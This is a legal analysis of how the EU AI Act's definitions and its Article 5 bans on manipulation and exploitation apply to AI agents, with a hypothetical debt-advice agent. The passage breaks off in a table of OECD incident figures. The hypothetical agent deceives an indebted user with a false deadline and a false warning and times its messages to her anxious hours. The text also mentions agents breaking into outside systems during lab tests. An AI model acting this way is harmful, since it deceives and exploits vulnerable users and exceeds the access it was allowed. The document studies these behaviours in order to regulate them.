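# Does the EU AI Act already apply to AI agents? The bans on manipulation and exploitation, and the gaps

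## What an AI agent is and how the AI Act is built

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets safety requirements for others and places separate duties on the companies that develop the most versatile AI models. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions through software tools, with little human involvement in each step. The Act does not define AI agents and has no rule that addresses them by name. Regulators and the companies that sell or use agents therefore have to work out whether, and how far, the existing rules apply to agents.

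The gap exists partly because the Act was written before agents came into wide use. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on assumptions from before that change, including that an AI system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is on the market. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that lawmakers deliberately regulated AI systems in general, whatever their internal design, so that they would not have to rewrite the definitions each time the technology changed. The two accounts are compatible because a definition can be wide enough to include agents while the duties attached to it still suit older products better.

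### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce new text in reply to an input. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding other parts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. The model plans, and a memory holds the record of the task so far and sometimes keeps information between sessions. Tools such as web search, file access or a connection to another company's software let the model's output take effect outside the conversation.

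These parts work in a loop. A person gives the agent a general goal. The agent splits it into smaller tasks, calls a tool for the first one, reads the result and revises its plan. It continues this way until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. In the definition Syed and colleagues use, people check the work much less often than the agent acts.

In an everyday customer service case, a customer might write to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's AI agent looks up the refund policy, retrieves the order from the customer database and checks the purchase date against the policy. It then instructs the payment service to return the money. If the payment service reports an error, the agent may try again or open a ticket for an employee. Finally, it writes to the customer, without anyone at the shop having approved the individual steps.

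A plain chatbot would only have explained the refund policy. Syed and colleagues stress that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to an account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. Gardhouse and colleagues give a small real example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

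The boundary between chatbots and agents is not sharp. Many chatbots can search the web, and some agents ask for confirmation before every action. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, calls the boundary blurry and still evolving. It says there is broad agreement only that an agent, at minimum, takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment.

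### How an agent meets the definition of an AI system

Since no rule names agents, the first legal question is whether an agent counts as an "AI system", the main object that the Act regulates. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the fullest official reading of the definition. The refund agent can be tested against each element.

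The definition begins with "a machine-based system", which covers both the hardware and the software that make up an agent. The system must also operate "with varying levels of autonomy", which the Commission interprets as requiring little autonomy. A program that waits for a person to type something in still has enough if no human controls or exactly specifies its output. An ordinary chatbot meets this requirement, and an agent that pays refunds unsupervised easily meets it. The definition sets no upper limit on autonomy and no threshold above which a system would move into a different legal category.

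The definition adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning a capacity for self-learning that changes its behaviour during use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so an agent can meet the definition without it. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's memory and its adjustments to feedback as adaptiveness. Storing notes about a customer is arguably not self-learning, though, since the underlying model stays the same.

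An AI system also works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". Developers encode explicit objectives directly. Implicit ones show only in the system's behaviour, and may come from its training data or its contact with the environment. The refund agent's explicit objective is to settle complaints, but training may also have left it with implicit ones, perhaps including a readiness to grant discounts, as in the vending machine example. The Commission distinguishes these objectives from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends and describes in its instructions and sales material. The two can differ, and the Act's high-risk rules depend largely on the intended purpose.

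AI systems differ from ordinary software in their capacity to infer "how to generate outputs". Acting without supervision is not enough to meet the definition. A script that pays a refund whenever a form contains the word "broken" moves money with no human involved, but it is not an AI system because a person wrote every rule it follows. The agent does meet the definition, because its language model learned from data how to interpret a complaint and choose the next step.

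Article 3(1) gives "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of outputs. Actions are not on the list, but the Commission comes close to describing an action when it explains a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. A recommendation becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically. On this reading, the refund is a decision. If an employee had to approve each payment, the agent would be producing recommendations, but it would still be an AI system.

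The last element is that outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Virtual environments include data flows and other software, so a new entry in a payment database is enough. A text generator can also satisfy this wording, because "content" is one of the listed outputs and the Commission treats influence on the environment as a feature of AI systems generally. Nannini and colleagues therefore probably claim too much when they write that the wording captures exactly what distinguishes agents from models that merely produce text.

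A typical agent thus meets the definition, though Gardhouse and colleagues say more cautiously that "most" agents do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change that definition. It revised one other definition in Article 3 and added two on company size. Meeting the definition does not necessarily subject an agent to regulatory requirements under the Act, and the European Commission's guidelines expect the vast majority of AI systems to face none.

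### One product, two regulated objects

Companies that sell agents commonly build them on a language model that another company has trained. The Act regulates such models separately, as "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, distinguishes models from systems. According to its text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves. An agent has an interface, tools and often a memory, so it counts as an AI system.

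One product therefore contains two regulated objects, as Nannini and colleagues point out. Suppose a software firm builds the refund agent on a model that it rents from an AI laboratory. The laboratory must comply with Chapter V of the Act, which covers the model. The software firm and the shop must comply with the rules for AI systems, which cover the agent and include the bans. This division matters particularly for manipulation, because an agent's tendency to mislead customers may come from the model's training, while the ban applies to the system.

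In practice, the line between a model and a system is harder to draw than recital 97 suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to vocabulary that researchers developed for classical agent designs and early machine learning. Even the word "model" fits today's language models badly, because it is not obvious what they are models of.

### Providers and deployers

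The Act assigns duties by role. The most important roles here are provider and deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines along with the Act's other terms. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. Placing on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

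In the refund example, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the agent, and the shop is the deployer. The customer has neither role, and neither does someone who uses an agent at home to plan a holiday, though the company that supplied that agent still has a provider's duties. A laboratory that sells an agent built on its own model is the provider of both.

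The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU. Article 2, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers providers anywhere in the world that place systems or models on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people in the Union use the system's output.

### The layers of the Act

The duties of a provider or deployer depend on which layers of the Act apply, and several can apply to the same agent. Article 5 bans certain practices, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and the untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases.

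Most of the Act's substantive duties, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice.

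Under Article 50's transparency duties, interactive systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and generated content must carry marks that machines can detect. Chapter V requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce large-scale harms. According to Nannini and colleagues, this class includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and any others that the Commission designates.

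An agent's place in this scheme depends little on its architecture. Nannini and colleagues determine it from the domain in which the agent works, the external actions it performs and the people whose rights it affects. The refund agent is mainly subject to transparency duties, but much the same software is a high-risk system when used to rank job applicants. Article 4 also places a light duty on providers and deployers of every AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus softened that duty, which previously called for a sufficient level of understanding.

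### What applies now

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus delayed some of them. The Commission proposed this amendment in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply. According to its recitals, the stages were delayed because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time.

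| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original bans, including those on manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the bans, the transparency duties and the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; content marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
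| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amended Article 113 in the European Union's Omnibus text confirms the dates for the bans and the high-risk rules, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The bans on manipulation and exploitation kept their original date. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then, the bans had applied to companies for eighteen months. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them.

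The delay affects agents already on sale. A recruitment agent is classed as high-risk, but its provider will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, an agent that was on the market before that date will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The bans in Article 5 contain no such exemption for older systems. For now, those bans and the transparency duties are the Act's main rules on how a high-risk agent may treat the people it deals with.

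## What the bans on manipulation and exploitation require

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) prohibit manipulation and exploitation by AI systems only when several conditions are all met. An agent can lie to a customer, or profit from a frightened one, and still fall outside both bans because one condition is missing. The conditions come from the final text of the Act, as held by the Council of the European Union, and lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 29. The recital's wording has not changed since adoption, according to the reference page *Recital 29*.

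The fullest explanation of each condition is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The Commission published them two days after the bans began to apply and acknowledges that, like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they are non-binding. Paragraph 57 calls for a narrow interpretation, because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. But paragraph 93 calls for a comprehensive approach to harm, and paragraph 115 for a precautionary one where children or other vulnerable groups are at risk. Much will depend on the facts of each case, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also expects a case-by-case assessment, according to its *Prohibited practices*.

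### The conditions of the manipulation ban

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
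4. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
5. As a result, they take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken".
6. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

In paragraph 60, the European Commission treats the distortion, the impaired ability and the changed decision as one condition, so its own list has four conditions.

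Agents on sale in the EU easily meet the opening condition. Under paragraph 12 of the guidelines, this holds whether customers reach them through an app, a cloud service or a programming interface. The Act does not define "use", but the European Commission interprets it broadly in paragraph 14. It includes building the system into other services and any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, even if the provider could not have foreseen it. The ban binds both providers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities.

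The technique is harder to establish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that change, the ban would barely apply to agents built on language models, which influence people mainly through words they can read.

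Subliminal techniques work outside a person's conscious awareness. In paragraph 65, the European Commission gives the familiar examples of images that flash past too quickly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. It also counts drawing a person's attention away from other content and altering their sense of time as subliminal, which goes well beyond the word's everyday meaning.

Paragraph 67 defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically take advantage of cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation. Under paragraph 68, a technique can qualify even if the person notices it, as long as they cannot control or resist its effect. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages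 to an individual. An agent with a memory and access to customer records has the means to do this. The ban does not require intent to harm, and in paragraph 69 the Commission even applies it to manipulation that no human intended, although the word "purposefully" makes that reading contestable.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. In paragraph 73, the European Commission describes a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. A language model that invents a fact by accident may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users about such errors and built in safeguards. That leniency does not extend to systems meant for sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as health, education and elections. Debt advice is not listed, but the list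 is not exhaustive. Telling people that they are talking to an AI system reduces the risk of deception but does not eliminate it.

### When influence becomes distortion

A technique of this kind must also change what people do. The European Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour (paragraph 76) and takes "appreciably impairing" to mean substantially reducing a person's ability to decide for themselves (paragraph 78). To make an informed decision, people must know the available options and the risks and benefits of each, and have some understanding of how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour (paragraph 79). Few chatbot users could explain how the system may be affecting them, so an authority that took this last requirement literally would find impaired decisions almost everywhere.

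The European Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, for the standard of proof. Under that directive, an authority has to show that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer, a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's purchase. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. In its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, the Court also accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

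Paragraph 81 applies this test to the AI Act. Authorities normally look at the average member of the group the system targets. Where the manipulation is too personalised for an average to be useful, they may examine its effect on a particular individual. This matters for agents because two users of the same agent may never see the same message.

"Objective" and "effect" are alternatives, so the effect is enough even where nobody had such an objective. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or, in the European Commission's view, the system itself, and it seldom appears in the sales material. Paragraph 84 gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The ban applies if the chatbot plays on users' weaknesses and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and some of them can be expected to follow the advice and suffer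 a heart attack.

In the same paragraph of its guidelines, the European Commission concludes that the effect on behaviour need not have occurred yet if there are sufficient signs that it is likely. The Act's wording supports this less clearly. In Article 5(1)(a), "reasonably likely" refers only to the harm, so a company could argue that if nobody aimed to distort behaviour, the ban applies only when at least one real person has made a different decision. No Court of Justice ruling settles the point, and the guidelines rely on consumer law by analogy.

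### Significant harm

The European Commission explains in paragraphs 86 to 89 that the relevant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Physical harm includes damage to property. Psychological harm is harder to measure and often builds up over time, and recital 29 expressly includes harms that accumulate. Financial and economic harm covers lost money, exclusion from financial services and economic instability. Under paragraph 90, authorities can weigh different kinds of harm together, for instance when addictive design causes anxiety that keeps someone awake.

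Neither the Act nor the guidelines set an amount in euros or a medical threshold at which harm becomes "significant". In paragraph 92 the European Commission borrows a set of considerations from other EU laws:

- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine
- the person's existing situation and the cumulative effect of repeated actions
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects
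- how vulnerable those people are
- how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it

Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally count as significant harm. A harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child or a disabled person.

This threshold often decides whether a design is lawful. Paragraph 88 gives an example of the harm that the ban targets: a companion app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. A similarly human-like companion app falls outside the ban under paragraph 134 if it only keeps users more engaged and is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, similarly concludes that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases of addictive design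 and of dark patterns, meaning interfaces that push people into choices they did not intend. The most harmful self-help chatbots may also fall under the bans. For milder cases, the Commission points to other EU laws and promises to monitor developments.

The technique must plausibly lead to the harm by changing the person's behaviour. To judge whether it does, the European Commission tells authorities in paragraph 94 to consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took suitable measures against it. This adds something close to a negligence test to a ban whose text contains nothing about precautions. The test helps careful companies, but it also gives others a reason to argue that nobody could have predicted what their system would do. Causes outside the system do not count if the company could neither foresee nor control them. Paragraph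 96 gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider does not know about.

The person harmed does not have to be the person the system influenced. If a chatbot incites a user to attack members of a minority, the victims may never have used it. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to "another person or group of persons", whereas Article 5(1)(b) mentions only "another person". The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the two consistently because recital 29 refers to groups in connection with both bans (paragraph 120). Under both bans, the harm has to result from someone's distorted behaviour, so the wording does not cover an agent that empties a stranger's bank account by itself.

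### Lawful persuasion

Advertisers, doctors and teachers all try to change people's behaviour, and the ban is not meant to stop them. In paragraphs 127 to 131, the European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. In the Commission's examples, a company is persuading if it analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but manipulating if it secretly reads their emotions to detect when they are most likely to buy and then offers them more expensive products.

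A suspect technique can be lawful if people consent to it. A language course may use subliminal methods if it operates openly and learners freely choose it. Recital 29 also protects medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, where practitioners follow the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent.

The Act gives businesses only limited protection. Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the applicable law should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. A company cannot defend itself merely by calling its messages advertising, since an advertisement can still contain a prohibited technique. Compliance with other laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, can help to show compliance with these two bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but does not prove it. Whether persuasion aligns the interests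 of both sides works better as one sign among several than as a test, because a strict test would rule out much ordinary advertising.

### The conditions of the exploitation ban

The exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b) has a shorter list:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation".
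3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of that person or of someone in that group.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or another person, or is reasonably likely to.

Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 that vulnerable people already have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might. Article 5(1)(b) also omits the wording about a decision that the person "would not have otherwise taken". In practice, an authority still needs some idea of how the person would otherwise have behaved to show that a system distorted their behaviour.

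The manipulation ban requires a technique, whereas the exploitation ban requires that a system exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complex technology. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. Under paragraph 109, a "specific" social or economic situation is a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The European Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, migration status and over-indebtedness may also count. It excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, but a system that exploits lonely people can still fall under the manipulation ban.

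Exploiting a vulnerability means objectively making use of it in a harmful way. The guidelines' clearest financial example is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes in dire financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. The advertisements need not contain any false statements. Under paragraph 110, however, a system whose biased training data happens to disadvantage poor people does not automatically exploit them, because it does not target them. That changes if the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and that significant harm is likely to follow, but does not correct it.

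The same conduct can meet the conditions of both bans. The European Commission proposes a rule of thumb for these cases in paragraph 125. The manipulation ban takes precedence if the practice would work on anyone, and the exploitation ban applies instead if it targets one of the listed vulnerable groups. The Act itself doesn't set this order of priority, so an authority that doubts it can prove a breach of one ban could still try the other.

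### An agent that advises a person in debt

The European Commission has marked debt as an area to monitor. In a summer 2025 consultation, some respondents asked for stricter rules on AI in debt collection because energy, telecom and financial companies increasingly use it. A hypothetical case about debt advice shows how the conditions work together.

Marta takes home €1,650 a month, owes €7,200 on three credit cards and has missed two payments. She has booked an appointment with a free advice service at her town hall, which could arrange for her to repay the debt without interest, at €150 a month for 48 months. She also signs up for a free "debt coach", an AI agent that a financial firm has built and runs under its own name. The firm arranges loans and charges a fee for each one, but does not tell users about the fee. It has set the agent to focus on people who have missed payments, because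 they accept offers more often.

Over five weeks the agent sends Marta 38 messages. It learns from her replies that she worries most late in the evening, and it moves its messages to that time. In the fourth week it warns her that a creditor is about to seize part of her wages, although her creditors have only sent reminders. It then tells her that its loan offer ends at midnight, which is also untrue. Marta cancels her appointment and accepts. The agent completes the application and pays off the cards.

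The new loan is for €8,000, of which €7,200 goes to the credit card companies and €800 to the firm. Interest is 2.5% a month, which is legal in Marta's country. Over 48 months she will pay about €288 a month, or €13,826 in total. That is €6,626 more than she would pay under the town hall's plan, or roughly four months' wages.

Under the manipulation ban, the firm is both provider and deployer, and it both put the agent into service and uses it. The false warning and the false deadline are deceptive techniques, and the late-evening timing is a manipulative one. Marta decided without knowing the true state of her debts or that the firm had a stake in the loan. The cancelled appointment is strong evidence that she would otherwise have chosen differently. Losing four months' pay over four years, when she was already in arrears, is very probably a significant harm under the criteria in paragraph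 92. The firm could foresee this harm because it knew her income and the price of the loan. Although the interest rate was legal, the conversation was not lawful persuasion, because the firm hid its stake and the agent gave her false information.

The exploitation ban fits the case equally well. Marta is over-indebted, which the European Commission says may be covered, and the firm's agent seeks out people in that position. An authority would not need to prove the lies to apply this ban. Under paragraph 125, this is the ban to apply because the firm targets a vulnerable group.

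The results shift when one fact changes and everything else stays the same:

| Changed fact | Manipulation ban | Exploitation ban |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote a fixed script that sends the messages | Does not apply: no AI system | Does not apply: no AI system |
| The agent is truthful, discloses the fee and the free service, and ignores her moods | Does not apply: no prohibited technique | Arguable |
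| Marta can easily pay her debts, and the agent plays on her loneliness | Still applies if the loss is significant for her | Does not apply: no listed vulnerability |
| Marta had already chosen the same loan | Fails in her case | Fails in her case |
| The loan costs €916 more than the town hall's plan | Probably does not apply: harm too small | Probably does not apply, with more doubt |
| Marta cancels the loan in time and loses nothing | Still applies | Still applies |
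| Marta's brother guaranteed the loan and has to repay it | Still applies | Still applies |

The truthful agent is the hardest case. It uses no prohibited technique, so the manipulation ban does not apply. But the firm still targets people with missed payments and offers them an expensive loan, much like the predatory advertisements in paragraph 110. The firm would answer that the agent has not distorted the behaviour of someone who has just read about a free alternative and still takes the loan. An authority could reply that desperate people knowingly accept bad offers, and that legislators deliberately left the informed-decision test out of Article 5(1)(b). If the firm also stopped targeting people in arrears and offered every user the same loan on the same terms, there would be little exploitation left. Under paragraph 133, a bank offering helpful products may even take a client's economic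 situation into account to protect and support them.

If Marta had already chosen the same loan, the messages did not change her decision, and her complaint would fail. An authority could still pursue the firm over its other users, because on the European Commission's reading, a system meets the condition if it is likely to distort their decisions. Similarly, the ban still applies if Marta cancels in time and loses nothing, because significant harm to users like her remains reasonably likely.

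The cheaper loan would be for €7,200 over 48 months at 0.5% interest a month, with no fee. Marta would pay about €169 a month, €19 more than under the town hall's plan. The extra €19 would not be significant harm for most people, but it might contribute to significant harm for someone in arrears, so the result under the exploitation ban is less certain. If her employer closed five months later and she could no longer pay, that further loss would come from an outside event and would not count against the firm unless the firm could have foreseen it.

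If 100,000 people take the cheaper loan, they lose €91.6 million in total. Under paragraph 92 the number of people affected is relevant, but under paragraph 91 the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A firm whose agent takes a modest sum from each of very many people may therefore stay below the threshold of both bans, however much it earns. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, as the European Commission notes in paragraph 136, so consumer authorities could still act against the false warning and the false deadline.

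## The case that existing rules already cover agents

In the debt coach example, it hardly mattered that the coach was an agent. How the software planned its messages, or which tools it used to complete the loan application, made no difference. People who believe the Act already covers agents think the law should work this way.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply to agents. The statement appears on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that answers questions about the law. It is undated but probably from mid-2026, because it gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules and refers to August 2026 as in the future.

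The Commission calls the bans on manipulation and exploitation "particularly relevant" among the rules for AI systems. Complying with them may require designing and developing an agent with safeguards, to avoid prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission does not list any safeguards, but for the debt coach they might include testing before release whether the agent invents deadlines when a user hesitates, and preventing it from timing its messages to a user's worst hours. On this reading, a provider has to consider the bans while building the agent, since Article 5 already prohibits putting a manipulative system on the market.

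The claim that the rules are "sufficient to cover" agents is about scope, and the Commission does not say that the rules protect people well enough from agents. It describes its considerations as "only preliminary at this stage" because the technology is recent and changing fast. The AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks of agents if it sees a need. It has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating how safe and secure agents are.

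*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly said at an AI summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans.

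Virkkunen's claim relies on a different part of the Act from the Service Desk's remarks on manipulation. The public debate in autumn 2026 was mainly about agents that had broken into outside companies' systems during laboratory tests, and the Commission responded by citing the duties of model providers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that those duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two parts overlap, since the Commission named harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks under the new rules when enforcement began, alongside loss of control and cyber offence (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But showing that the duties for model providers are sound would not prove that the bans work for agents, or vice versa.

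### Why the Act does not name agents

The Commission's position rests on the argument that the Act is technology-neutral. It regulates what an AI system does and how this affects people, whatever the system's internal design. The drafters had good reason to write it this way, because almost four years passed between the Commission's proposal and when the first bans took effect, and a law written around the products of 2021 would have missed today's agents.

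Article 5(1)(a) refers to a system, a technique, a distorted decision and a harm. If the firm behind the debt coach gave it more tools, or replaced its language model with a design nobody has invented yet, an authority would still ask the same questions about the same false deadline.

A special rule for agents would also have to define an agent, and the Commission already considers the boundary blurry. If the rule covered software that takes ten steps without asking a person, a company could avoid it by adding a confirmation button after the ninth. The button would not help the company under the existing ban, because an agent that deceives a customer meets the same conditions whether or not she has to click "continue" between false statements.

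In a Reuters interview published in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen also responds to some technology companies' claim that the Act is already out of date. She says lawmakers anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring of models. So the Act obliges someone to look for risks that nobody foresaw.

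Neither argument is as strong for the bans as for the rest of the Act. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) do not specify a technology, but they do require the harm to come about through a person's distorted behaviour. The bans are also harder to update. The European Commission calls the Act a "flexible and future-proof legal instrument", and it can add high-risk uses to Annex III itself, through secondary legislation, if they fall within the eight listed areas and pose a comparable risk. But if the wording of the bans turns out to be too narrow for agents, only Parliament and the Council can change it, by amending the Act.

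### The first yearly review of the bans

Under Article 112, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of bans and the high-risk uses in Annex III need to change. It missed its first deadline, in August 2025, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Commission published the review, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026. It is the most systematic official check of whether the bans leave gaps, although the Commission does not mention AI agents in it.

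The Act sets out criteria for extending the high-risk list but none for adding a ban, so the European Commission inferred a test from the purpose of Article 5. At least two conditions must both hold:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the current bans do not cover it.
2. Other EU laws leave the gap open, so that the Act's bans need review.

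Under this test, agents would justify a new ban only if they made possible a harmful practice that neither Article 5 nor any other EU law already dealt with. The requirement that no other law deal with the practice is demanding, as the cheaper loan in the debt coach example shows. That loan probably escapes both bans, but consumer law still forbids the agent's false deadline, so the Commission could conclude that there is no gap to fill. The Commission concedes, however, that other laws approach problems from different angles, with different means of enforcement, and may not fully deal with an unacceptable practice.

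The Commission then collected evidence from three sources. It first asked the Member States through the AI Board, where national representatives advise on the Act. Most of those present at the relevant subgroup saw no need to change the bans, and nine Member States confirmed this in writing. They preferred to return to the question later because the bans had only just begun to apply, nobody was enforcing them yet, and there were hardly any cases. This supports leaving the list of bans unchanged for now, but it is weak evidence that the list is complete.

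The second source was a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society organisations and five from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or roughly 55 to 60, proposed additional bans, and most did not want to remove any. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as considering the bans sufficient, and the consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems. The share who proposed no additional bans, almost nine in ten, is therefore a poor measure of how many respondents had considered the bans and found them adequate.

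The Commission judged that existing rules already dealt with many of the proposals. It decided that others, including those on cloned voices in consumer applications and AI-generated personas in political messaging, did not meet the threshold for a ban at the current stage of AI development and use. Both techniques would be useful to a manipulative agent, which would still have to comply with Article 5(1)(a) if it used them. But an authority would have to prove distortion and significant harm in each case. A specific ban could have removed the need for that proof.

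### What 3,791 incidents show

The European Commission's third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the news. It listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission published only approximate shares, and the numbers in this table are calculated from those.

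| Where the Commission placed the incidents | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other law, such as copyright disputes and military uses | Almost half | Just under 1,900 |
| Regulated products under Annex I, mainly medical devices and self-driving cars | About 10% | 380 |
| Transparency duties, or hypothetical risks that had harmed nobody | The remainder | 400 or slightly more |
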